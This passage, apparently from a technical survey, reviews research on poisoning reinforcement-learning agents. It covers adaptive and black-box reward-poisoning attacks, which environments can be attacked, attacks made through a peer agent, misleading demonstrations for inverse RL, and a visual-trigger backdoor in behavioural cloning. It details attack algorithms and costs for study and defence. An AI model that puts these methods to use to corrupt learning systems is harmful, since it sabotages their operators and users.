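For a given target policy, Zhang and colleagues measure how far the best target action falls short of the optimal action in each state and take the largest gap. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times that gap, the attacker cannot make the agent keep the target policy, although the agent may not settle on the original optimal policy either. If Δ is above (1 + γ)/2 times the gap, even a non-adaptive attack succeeds. In the two-state example the gap is 0.9, so the thresholds are 0.045 and 0.855, the same as Ma and colleagues' bounds for stored data. These results assume that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

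Adaptive attacks are useful mainly because they can be much faster. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait until the agent happens to try the relevant actions. Suppose the agent prefers to go right along a chain of states and the attacker needs it to reach the left end. If the agent chooses randomly between left and right 10% of the time, it moves left on 5% of steps, so the chance of four left moves in a row is 1 in 160,000. In the worst case, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of states.

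An adaptive attacker can use rewards to lead the agent to the right place. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack starts with the target state farthest from where the agent begins. It sets temporary targets that guide the agent there, and changes each reward by just enough to put the desired action at the top of the table. Once the agent has learned the target action in that state, the attack moves on to the next one while preserving what it has already achieved. If there are k target states, the expected number of off-target steps is at most

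k × |S||A|H / (1 − e) + |A| / (1 − e) × (|A|/e)ᵏ × D,

where e is the probability of a random action and H is the maximum length of an episode. D is the expected time to travel between the two states that are farthest apart, when the agent takes the quickest route apart from its random actions.

The first term grows linearly with the number of states. The second grows exponentially with k. With two actions and 10% exploration, each extra target state multiplies it by 20. In grid-shaped environments whose episodes are not too long, the whole bound is polynomial in the number of states, but only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number. Δ must also be large enough that it never restricts the attack. Zhang and colleagues' general theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of off-target steps for non-adaptive attacks, so it does not rule out a faster non-adaptive attack.

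Zhang and colleagues first tested their attacks on a chain of five states, where each move gave a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal gave 1. The attacker wanted the agent to turn back and walk into a wall. The safety threshold was 0.0069, and the threshold above which a non-adaptive attack must succeed was 0.132. With a limit of 0.2, the non-adaptive attack left the agent off target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The Fast Adaptive Attack, with a limit of 1, reduced that average to 30.4 steps. Its advantage came partly from the higher limit, which was as large as the reward for reaching the goal. When they set the limit at 0.1 for every attack, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones.

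Zhang and colleagues then gave every attack a limit of 2 and varied the chain from 3 to 12 states. As the chain got longer, the number of off-target steps grew roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks. An attacker who can make large changes therefore gains much by adapting. These experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which does not meet the conditions of the threshold theorems.

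The attack is itself a decision process, so an attacker can also use reinforcement learning to solve it. Zhang and colleagues did this with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They penalised it according to how far the target actions' Q-values fell below those of the other actions, which gave it a smoother signal than a count of off-target steps. Starting from scratch, TD3 did not achieve all the target actions in any of four experiments. When it started from the hand-designed Fast Adaptive Attack and learned adjustments to it, the number of off-target steps in the five-state chain fell to 13. For one target policy in a 10 × 10 grid, the combination succeeded in about 500 steps, half as many as the Fast Adaptive Attack alone.

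### Attackers who know neither the learner nor the environment

A dishonest seller on a shopping site can post fake purchases and reviews, but knows little about the market or the site's ranking algorithm. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe U2, an attack for this situation. It targets L agents that learn one after another in the same environment, for T steps each, such as personal assistants that each adapt to their users. The attacker sees every state, action and true reward, but knows nothing in advance about the rewards, the transitions or the learning algorithms. The attacker tries to minimize the average size of the reward change per step, plus a penalty λ for each step on which an agent departs from the attacker's target policy.

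If the attacker knew the environment, the best attack that left the rewards for target actions unchanged would lower the reward for every other action by its gap, as defined in the previous section. Rakhsha and colleagues note that no smaller penalty would work for any of these actions, so this attack is the best under any norm used to measure the change. An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to see the agents try every action in every state to estimate the gaps, but good learners soon stop trying actions that look bad.

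U2 solves this problem by replacing every reward for the first few agents with a fair coin flip, worth 0 or 1. All policies then have the same expected reward per step, but an agent that has rarely tried an action cannot tell whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest. An algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy in every environment must therefore try each action often enough to find out. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of tries that is proportional to 1/α², where α is how far from optimal the agent's final policy may be (not the learning rate). Halving α quadruples the minimum amount of data the attacker gets.

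After each of these agents, the attacker estimates the true rewards and transitions, with margins of error that shrink as the data accumulate. It then works out penalties that would succeed in every environment consistent with the data. When no penalty can exceed the ideal one by more than a chosen amount m, the attacker stops exploring and applies the penalties to all the remaining agents. With high probability, the average cost is at most

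(k₀/L) × (cost per step while exploring) + (largest ideal penalty + λ + m) × (share of suboptimal steps).

The attacker needs at most k₀ agents for exploration, and k₀ grows only logarithmically with L. The cost per step while exploring depends mainly on the size of the true rewards. An attacker who knew the environment from the start would incur neither the first term nor the m in the second. If the attacker used 50 of 10,000 agents for exploration, the first term would be 0.5% of the exploration cost per step. Both terms tend to zero as L and T grow.

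These guarantees may require a lot of data. The number of observations needed for each state-action pair is proportional to 1/m² when m is small, and one part of the formula contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99. The theorem also requires α to be less than about 0.35 times the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. With 1,000 states, that share is at most 0.001, so the agents would have to come within about 0.00035 of the optimal score.

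The cost measure also doesn't reflect how conspicuous the exploration would be. An agent whose rewards are all coin flips learns nothing about its real task, which would give its operator good reason to investigate. Rakhsha and colleagues show that an attacker who has already watched many other agents learn in the same environment can estimate the penalties from those observations and skip the exploration.

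### Attacks on deep reinforcement learning

All of the attacks above need a finite list of states. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for problems where no such list is possible, such as controlling a simulated robot whose state includes the exact angle and speed of every joint. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attack these learners in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker knows which states and actions are possible, but not the learning algorithm, the true rewards or the dynamics, and keeps no record of past steps. It only wants the best policy that the agent finds during training to perform badly, so it has no target policy in the usual sense.

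Both main attacks begin with a randomly generated policy. The *action evasion* attack subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent does what the random policy would do. Suppose the agent must escape a maze where, at some crossroads, only one direction leads to the exit. The random policy will probably pick the right direction at one of these crossroads, so the agent will learn to avoid it there and never get out. In an open space, the agent could avoid the penalised moves by taking another route. The *action inducing* attack therefore penalises every action except the random policy's, which teaches the agent to wander aimlessly. Continuous actions, such as the force applied to a joint, count as the same if they are close enough.

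Xu and colleagues tested the attacks in eight standard environments. Four were simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and four were simulated robots. The agents used six well-known algorithms and trained for 80,000 to 600,000 steps. Xu and colleagues capped the share of steps on which the attacker could alter the reward, the size of each change, and the total change per episode.

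The table shows results for Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. The agents learned with SAC or TD3, two algorithms for continuous actions. Each score is for the best policy found, averaged over ten runs. As a baseline, Xu and colleagues altered rewards by a fixed amount at random times.

| Attack | Share of steps altered | Score with SAC | Score with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
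| None | 0% | 3,496 | 3,502 |
| Random times | 1% | 3,355 | 3,482 |
| Random times | 2% | 3,492 | 3,021 |
| Action inducing | 1% | 2,224 | 963 |
| Action inducing | 2% | 2,901 | 1,501 |
| Action evasion | 1% | 2,220 | 159 |
| Action evasion | 2% | 55 | 23 |

Altering 2% of the rewards was enough for the action evasion attack to prevent either agent from learning to hop. The averages are not entirely stable, since the action inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1%. The ranking of the two attacks changed in other environments. Action inducing worked better on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, against dueling DQN, a version of deep Q-learning. The attacks failed against the same algorithm in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumption of an efficient learner may not have held there.

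The attacks altered few rewards, but by large amounts. Xu and colleagues estimated the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. The largest change they allowed to a single reward was 3 to 7 times this difference, depending on the environment. In Hopper, the per-reward cap was 25 and the difference was 4. They also say they kept the total change in an episode below the difference in total reward between these policies, but the total caps they list for MountainCar and Acrobot exceed it. In MountainCar, the total cap was 200 and the difference was 100.

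Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to a target policy of the attacker's choice. Their attack subtracts

Δ × (distance between the agent's action and the target action)

from each reward. If the actions are discrete, the distance is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. If they are continuous, it is a fraction of the largest possible distance between two actions. Xu and Singh call this the adaptive target attack, but it is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because the penalty does not depend on what the agent has learned. Like Rakhsha and colleagues' online attacks, it leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged.

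Xu and Singh assume that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent's actions during training stay within an average distance d of the optimal ones. They prove that the average distance from the target actions is then at most d + p, and the average reward change per step is at most (d + p) × Δ. Deep learning algorithms generally have no such guarantee, so only experiments can support the assumption that they learn efficiently. Δ also has to be large enough to make the target policy optimal. When Xu and Singh made it too small, the agent's actions were sometimes about as far from the target as with no attack.

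The experiments used three kinds of target policy: random ones, expert ones that performed as well as a good learner can, and medium ones that performed halfway between. An attacker might choose an expert policy as the target because a policy can score well and still contain some behaviour that its developers don't want. The table gives the average distance from the target actions, first without the attack and then with it.

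| Environment and learner | Δ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack moved the agent closer to the target in every case, but by very different amounts. On Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum that has to swing upwards, the agent took the random policy's action 98% of the time. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the distance from the medium target fell only from 0.50 to 0.33.

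Some of the budgets that Xu and Singh describe as very limited were large compared with the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. The average change per step is Δ times the distance, so it was 4.2 for the expert target on Hopper and 9.9 for the medium target on Walker2d. Xu and colleagues had earlier estimated that difference at only about 4 per step on Hopper and 5 on Walker2d. On Acrobot the average change was smaller, at 0.10 to 0.45 per step, compared with a difference of 0.8.

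In a further test on MountainCar and on HalfCheetah, a running robot, the attacker had to stop once it had used up a fixed budget. The agent stayed close to the target policy for a long time afterwards, because it rarely tried the actions that would have revealed the true rewards. On MountainCar, Xu and Singh also tried a variant that raised the reward for target actions as well as penalising the others. This variant altered the reward on every step and used up the same budget much earlier, and the agent drifted away from the target policy sooner.

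## Which target policies are expensive or impossible to teach

The attacks described so far can teach almost any policy in a small environment, because the attacker can lower the reward for each unwanted action separately and as far as necessary. Real attackers may be unable to do either. Some learners generalise from one action to another, so a false reward for one action also changes their estimates for others. A system that accepts only ratings from one to five stars limits how low a reward can go.

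### When actions share features

Large problems have too many states and actions for a table. Many learners therefore describe each state-action pair by a short list of d numbers, its *features*, written φ(s, a). In a linear Markov decision process, these features determine both the rewards and the transitions:

r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) × θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a) × θ_d

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) × P₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) × P_d(s′)

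Here θ is a list of d weights, and each Pᵢ is a distribution over next states. The optimal Q-values are then linear in the features too, so the learner can estimate d weights for each step of an episode instead of a value for every state-action pair.

Suppose a shop's recommender offers each customer a litre of cola, half a litre of cola or a litre of juice. The features are the litres of cola and of juice, and the reward is the profit, 0.8 per litre of cola and 0.6 per litre of juice. Each episode is a single sale, so transitions play no role. The table shows the true rewards and the false ones that an attacker might use for two different targets.

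| Offer | Features | True reward | Target: juice | Target: half a litre of cola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litre of cola | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Half a litre of cola | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Litre of juice | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

To promote juice, the attacker sets the cola weight to 0 and leaves the reward for juice unchanged. To promote the half-litre of cola at sublinear cost, the attacker has to leave its reward at 0.4, as in the online attacks of the previous section. But that implies a reward of 0.8 for a litre, which stays 0.4 ahead of the half-litre whatever the attacker does to the reward for juice.

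The attacker could still report a false reward only when the recommender sells a litre of cola. These reports would not fit the linear model, and the recommender would have to compromise. With ordinary least squares, it estimates the cola weight as

sum of (litres × reported reward) / sum of (litres²).

The half-litre looks better than the litre only if this weight is negative. Each honest half-litre sale adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the top of the fraction. To make the weight negative, the reported rewards for litre sales must total less than −200 after 1,000 honest half-litre sales, and less than −2,000 after 10,000. The total amount by which the attacker must change the rewards therefore grows in proportion to the number of sales.

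Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a general test for this problem. They call an environment attackable for a given target policy if, against every learner with sublinear regret, some attack with sublinear total cost makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes. The attacker knows the features, weights and transitions, and looks for false weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

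- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every non-target action a,
- φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ,
- the Euclidean norm of θ† is at most √d.

The first two conditions require that, at each step and in every state the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least the margin and its reward stays the same. The norm limit keeps the false rewards on a similar scale to the true ones. Since the Q-values of the target policy are linear in θ†, the problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. By the theorem, the environment is attackable if and only if the largest margin, ε\*, is positive. In the shop, ε\* is −0.4 for the half-litre of cola and at least 0.6 for juice.

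If ε\* is positive, the attacker uses the false weights to set the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The total cost is then sublinear, by the regret argument from the previous section.

For a negative ε\*, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one learner that resists attack, because their definition requires an attack to work against every learner. They use LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that fits linear Q-values by regularised least squares and adds a bonus for actions it has little data on. They strengthen the regularisation over time and show that the modified algorithm still has sublinear regret. They also class ε\* = 0 as robust, but their argument for that case covers only false rewards that are linear in the features.

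The theorem does not show that other learners resist such attacks. A recommender that kept a separate average for each of the three offers would be easy to attack, because a reported reward of 0 for a litre of cola would not conflict with honest reports for the half-litre. An attacker with a large enough budget could also succeed against the linear learner by changing the reward for the target action itself. With both weights at −0.2, the half-litre has a reward of −0.1 and the other two offers have −0.2, so the recommender would learn to sell half-litres. However, the attacker would have to lower the reward by 0.5 on every sale.

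Attackers who don't know the environment have to estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a two-stage attack for this case. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy to collect data on it, then uses the data to design penalties for other actions. The attack's cost over T episodes grows at most as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee depends on several conditions, including a particular type of learner and success in the first stage. If the method fails to find suitable penalties, another attack might still work.

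### How well the test predicted real attacks

Few realistic environments are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features for which an environment is approximately linear, and applied their test using those features. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the attacker's target was to keep the agent from its goal. In three control tasks, the targets were to make the HalfCheetah robot run backwards, send the car in MountainCar up the wrong hill, and hold a pendulum sideways instead of upright.

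CTRL finds different features each time it runs, so the test can class the same environment as attackable on one run and robust on another. For each task, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues collected 100 feature sets of each kind. They then attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes in each case.

One measure of the outcome was whether the attack cost grew more slowly over time than a straight line fitted to the start of the run. The other was whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each measure agreed with the test.

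| Environment | Attackable: cost growth | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: cost growth | Robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test was right in at least 88% of cases on either measure, which is good evidence that it can predict whether an attack on a learner with known features will succeed. This is much weaker evidence that some environments are safe, because both verdicts came from the same four environments with different learned features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say the result may not carry over to the original, non-linear environment.

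To get enough cases of each kind, the researchers stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings by hand. Some of the robust sets may therefore have been poor descriptions of the environment, from which a learner would have struggled to learn the target behaviour under any rewards. The experiments don't separate this explanation for their robustness from the one in the theorem.

Errors in the attacker's or defender's model can also change the verdict. In synthetic linear environments, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added random noise to the reward weights. When ε\* was more than 0.1 from zero, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of cases. When ε\* was closer to zero, that figure fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the features often reversed the verdict even at low levels, which matters because CTRL has to estimate the features.

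### Rewards with a fixed range

Even if every action has its own reward, the attacker may be unable to lower that reward far enough. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves this with an example in which all rewards, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1. Each episode has two steps, and at each step the agent can stay in its current state, A or B, or move to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and moving earns 1 from either state. The attacker wants the agent always to stay but cannot change the reward for staying.

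An agent that starts in A and stays there earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it moves to B and then stays there, it earns the reward for moving plus 0.6. The attacker can't lower the reward for moving below 0, so moving is still better by at least 0.1. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' test gives the same answer, ε\* = −0.1.

If the attacker could report a reward of −0.2 for moving, the total for that route would fall to 0.4 and the attack would succeed. Rangi and colleagues prove that, without limits on the rewards, changing rewards alone is always enough for the attack to succeed, even if the attacker knows neither the transitions nor the learning algorithm. Their attacker assumes the worst about the future instead of learning the transitions. If true rewards range from 0 to 1 and nine steps remain after the current one, the worst case is that the target policy earns nothing more and another policy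 earns 9. The attacker must then report a reward for a non-target action that is more than 9 below the reward for the target action. An interface that accepts only values from 0 to 1 would reject such reports. Against an efficient learner, the total change over T episodes grows roughly as √T.

An attacker who stays within the limits can also change the rewards for target actions. In the example, raising the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to just over 0.3 would be enough, a total change of slightly more than 0.1 in every episode that starts there. If every episode starts in A and the attacker only cares about the agent's behaviour there, the attacker can instead lower all the rewards in B to 0. The target policy never visits B, so the attacker has to make these changes only on the rare occasions when the agent goes there.

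Rangi and colleagues propose a third way, which requires control over the agent's actions as well as its rewards. Whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker secretly carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Every choice leads to the same next state as the target action, so the agent loses immediate reward by choosing differently and gains nothing later.

This attack works for any target policy whose actions have positive average rewards, and it requires no knowledge of the environment. The amount of tampering it needs also grows roughly as √T, although the bound is larger when those rewards are small. In the example, replacing actions alone would not be enough. The attacker could make every attempt to move count as staying, but both choices would then earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the target.

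The combined attack requires a position between the agent and its environment, such as control of a drone's radio link, so someone who can only submit false ratings cannot carry it out. Rangi and colleagues mention poachers who might interfere in this way with drones patrolling a conservation area.

### Choosing among acceptable policies

An attacker may accept any policy in some set. In the shop, an attacker who only wants to sell more cola can choose the litre as the target and avoid the problem with the half-litre. Enlarging the set of acceptable policies can never raise the minimum attack cost, but it can make the attack that achieves that minimum much harder to find.

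Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study this problem for a well-meaning designer. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state and changes the rewards so that every near-optimal policy uses only these actions in the states it visits. The designer tries to keep both the Euclidean norm of the reward change low and the agent's performance under the original rewards high. If the designer ignores performance, the problem is mathematically the same as that of an attacker with a set of acceptable target policies.

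A solution always exists if at least one policy is admissible, but Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding one with the minimum cost is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a cost within a factor of √((|S| × |A|)^(1−p)) of the minimum, for any p between 0 and 1. With 1,000 state-action pairs and p close to 0, that factor is about 32.

Finding the target policy that requires the smallest reward change is difficult because there are so many candidates. With two admissible actions in each of 50 states, there are about 10¹⁵ possible target policies. An attacker can efficiently compute a small reward change for any one of them, but has no efficient method that always finds the target requiring the smallest change.

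The problem becomes easy if actions do not affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Banihashem and colleagues show that, in this case, the single action that takes the smallest change to the rewards to promote is the admissible one with the highest original reward. Suppose one state has four actions, which earn 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the last two are admissible. To promote the third action with a margin of 0.1, the smallest change lowers the first two rewards to 0.8 and raises the third to 0.9, which has a Euclidean norm of about 0.37. Promoting the fourth action would take a change of about 0.70.

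This hardness result offers little protection against a real attacker. It shows only that finding the solution that needs the least budget is hard in the worst case, and an attacker with enough budget can pick any acceptable policy and solve the ordinary problem for it. Banihashem and colleagues also provide a local search method that looks for policies that need less budget, although it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

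### Acting through another agent

Some attackers cannot change the rewards but control another agent in the same environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) calls that agent the victim's peer. The victim's rewards and next states depend on what both agents do. During training, the attacker changes the peer's policy so that the target policy becomes the victim's best response. The attack cost measures how far the peer departs from its usual behaviour.

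In the simplest example, the peer chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or to do nothing. The victim earns 1 if it matches the peer, r if it does nothing and 0 otherwise. The peer normally chooses a, and the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the peer chooses a with probability q, choosing a earns the victim q on average and choosing b earns it 1 − q. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attack can make doing nothing better than both by a margin of ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε.

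With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the attacker succeeds by making the peer choose a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. This changes the probability of each action by 0.4, a total of 0.8. With r = 0.4, the attacker cannot make the victim do nothing through the peer's behaviour. An attacker with direct access to the rewards could raise r to 1 + ε.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-hard in general. The peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and how often the victim visits each state, and the constraints multiply these two effects. If the peer affects only the rewards and the target policy visits every state, the problem can be solved efficiently. The paper also gives bounds on the cost for this case, which are 0.15 and 1.6 in the example with r = 0.7.

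A search method found successful attacks in two small environments, at a lower attack cost than simpler methods. In one, the victim managed a warehouse's stock and the peer determined customer demand, which was normally random. The attacker wanted the victim to restock to seven items whenever it had fewer. In the other, both agents chose between left and right in a navigation task with nine states.

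The attacks became more expensive when the victim was more likely to settle for a policy slightly worse than the best one, because the target policy then had to outperform the alternatives by a larger margin. They were also more expensive when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time. In the harder settings the search found no solution, although it can miss attacks that exist. If none of the peer's possible policies makes the target optimal, a larger budget does not help, but an attacker could get around this limit by gaining access to the rewards or controlling more of the victim's surroundings.

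## Misleading demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning

When a learner works from demonstrations, an attacker has to supply or alter the demonstrated behaviour, because the learner receives no rewards to change. The natural measure of the attacker's effort is the number of false demonstrations.

### What a demonstration rules out

Many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that each state's reward is a weighted sum of the state's features, so the learner only has to find the weights. Each demonstrated choice then gives a linear inequality that rules out some weights.

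Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a floor of two rows of three tiles. The top middle tile is grey and the others are white. Every trip ends at the top left tile. A robot earns w on each white tile and g on the grey one, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose a person starts the robot at the top right and steers it down, along the bottom row and up to the goal. This detour takes four moves, while crossing the grey tile takes two. If the person chose the better route, then

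w + 0.9w + 0.81w + 0.729w + 0.656w ≥ w + 0.9g + 0.81w,

which simplifies to g ≤ 2.539w. The person also finished the trip instead of wandering about to collect more reward, so w cannot be positive. If each white tile costs 1, the grey tile must cost at least 2.539.

A demonstration that starts at the bottom right reveals less, because from there the robot can reach the goal in three moves whether or not it crosses the grey tile. Avoiding that tile shows only that g ≤ w ≤ 0. For example, both kinds of tile might have a reward of −1, in which case a robot at the top right should go straight across.

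In general, when a demonstrator takes action a in state s, the learner can infer for every alternative action b that

weights · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) lists the expected discounted amount of each feature if the robot takes a in s and then follows the demonstrator's policy. Ng and Russell proved in 2000 that this policy is optimal for exactly the weights that satisfy the inequalities from all states. Weights of zero always satisfy them, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns reward, but standard IRL methods avoid that solution if another exists.

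### The fewest demonstrations that convey a reward

A teacher who knows the reward can work out which demonstrations the learner needs. This is an example of *machine teaching*, the problem of choosing the smallest training set from which a given learner will reach a given conclusion. Brown and Niekum's algorithm solves it approximately for IRL:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the teacher's reward, and the inequalities that describe it.
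2. Remove the inequalities that follow from others. On the tiled floor, two remain: w ≤ 0 and g ≤ 2.539w.
3. Generate candidate demonstrations from every starting state and note which inequalities each one establishes.
4. Repeatedly pick the candidate that establishes the most inequalities still missing, until none is missing.

The last step is a standard greedy approximation for the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Brown and Niekum state that the result is within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. That figure applies to coverage, meaning that a fixed number of greedy picks establishes at least 63% as many inequalities as the best choice of the same size. It does not limit the total number of demonstrations, for which the usual bound is about 1 + ln m times the minimum for m inequalities, or 4 times the minimum for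 20 inequalities.

Brown and Niekum tested the algorithm on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, where each demonstration was one action in one cell. It chose about 17 demonstrations on average, and a learner trained on them took a wrong action in 0.7% of cells. An older method, which picked demonstrations to shrink the volume of the region of possible weights, stopped after 5 to 8 and left the learner wrong in 19% to 31% of cells. It stopped too early because two equally good actions in one state force an exact equality between weights, which flattens the region to zero volume even if most of the weights are still unknown. The older method also took between 9 minutes and 3 hours per grid, while the newer algorithm took about a second.

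The computation does not require the teacher's reward to be the right one, so an attacker can enter a false reward and get back a small set of demonstrations that convey it. On the tiled floor, an attacker who wants the robot to cross the grey tile can steer it straight across from the top right. That single demonstration reverses the inequality to g ≥ 2.539w. This use of the algorithm is a deduction from Brown and Niekum's method. They mention malicious demonstrations only as a reason to study teaching and as a subject for future work.

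The deduction gives the size of an attack only if the attacker supplies all the demonstrations. If an honest person has also demonstrated the detour, a learner that treats every demonstration as error-free will infer that g = 2.539w, which makes both routes equally good. Practical methods allow for mistakes, so the outcome depends on how many demonstrations favour each route and how much error the method assumes.

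An attacker can also mislead a learner by omission. Demonstrations from the bottom row alone are genuine, but they don't show how bad the grey tile is. Whether the robot later crosses it depends on how the learner chooses among the reward weights consistent with those demonstrations.

An attacker cannot teach some policies this way, because no weights make them strictly best. Suppose the shop from the previous section sells cola in bottles of half a litre, three-quarters of a litre and a litre, and the only feature is the number of litres. A demonstration in which the shop offers the middle size implies that neither the litre nor the half-litre is better, so the weight must be zero, which makes all three sizes equal. The attacker can teach the learner to offer the smallest or the largest bottle, but no number of demonstrations can make the middle one the unique best choice.

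### Teachers who adapt to the learner

Brown and Niekum's teacher provides all the demonstrations at once. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019), the teacher can see what the learner has learned so far. After every demonstration, the learner compares how much of each feature the demonstration contains with how much its own policy would collect from the same starting point, and raises the weights of features that the demonstration contains more of. A teacher who knows the current weights can choose the demonstration that moves them closest to the intended ones.

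With such a teacher, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the learner's performance within ε of the teacher's grows only as log(1/ε). For example, if each demonstration removed a tenth of the remaining error, 44 demonstrations would cut the error to about a hundredth of its original size, and another 44 would cut it to about a ten-thousandth. The theorem's main conditions are that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in reward, that the learner can represent a reward that produces nearly the right behaviour, and that the teacher always has a demonstration that pushes the weights in roughly the right direction. The last condition is restrictive because the teacher can only show behaviour that its own policy could produce.

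Kamalaruban and colleagues also designed a teacher that doesn't know how the learner works. It tests the learner from time to time and then demonstrates the task with the largest gap in reward. They tried both teachers in a driving simulation with eight types of lane. The learner could already avoid other cars and stones, and had to learn to keep off the grass, stay away from pedestrians and avoid a lane reserved for shared cars. It learned much faster from either teacher than from one that picked demonstrations at random.

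A second driving experiment used a more complicated rule, that drivers should use the reserved lane unless police are present. A learner with linear rewards could not represent this rule. The adaptive teacher kept repeating the same lesson, which the learner could not learn, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. An attacker would face the same problem if the learner's features could not represent the false goal.

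Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that fast learning suggests this type of IRL learner is "brittle to adversarial attacks". They did not test an attack or prove a theorem about one. Their guarantee covers a learner with a single teacher, so it can't be used to calculate how many false demonstrations would outweigh a stream of honest ones.

A learner may not observe the features that determine the reward. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives the example of five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. To this learner, that looks the same as going left and alternating between the first two cells, which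 earns −0.75. Alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right earns 0.25, and its mirror image earns −0.25. If the learner might adopt either the demonstrated policy or its mirror image, the teacher can improve the worst case from −0.75 to −0.25 by demonstrating this second policy instead of the optimal one.

Haug and colleagues measure this problem by the *teaching risk*, the largest change in true reward that can result from a unit-length change in the features that the learner cannot detect. With the reward weights scaled to length 1, the risk lies between 0 and 1. In the five-cell example it is 1, because the middle cell earns nothing and so the learner's only feature carries no information about reward. If the learner exactly matches the teacher on the features it observes, their true performance differs by at most the teaching risk multiplied by the greatest possible distance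 between the feature totals of two policies.

A high teaching risk both helps and hinders an attacker. Even flawless demonstrations may produce terrible behaviour, so sabotage can be hard to distinguish from bad luck. But if two policies look identical to the learner, no demonstrator can influence which one it adopts, so the attacker cannot reliably steer it to a particular one.

### Published attacks on learners from demonstrations

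A limited literature search found no theory of poisoned demonstrations comparable to the results on poisoned rewards, and no direct poisoning attack on an IRL learner. The closest work is on *behavioural cloning*, in which a learner copies the demonstrated action in each state without inferring a reward.

The attacker in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) has full access to the demonstrations but not to the model that will learn from them. It plants a backdoor by hiding a visual pattern in some of the recorded images. When the trained model later sees this pattern, it takes an action the attacker chose, such as accelerating at a red light. The attacker doesn't change any of the demonstrated actions, so checking the actions alone would not reveal the attack.

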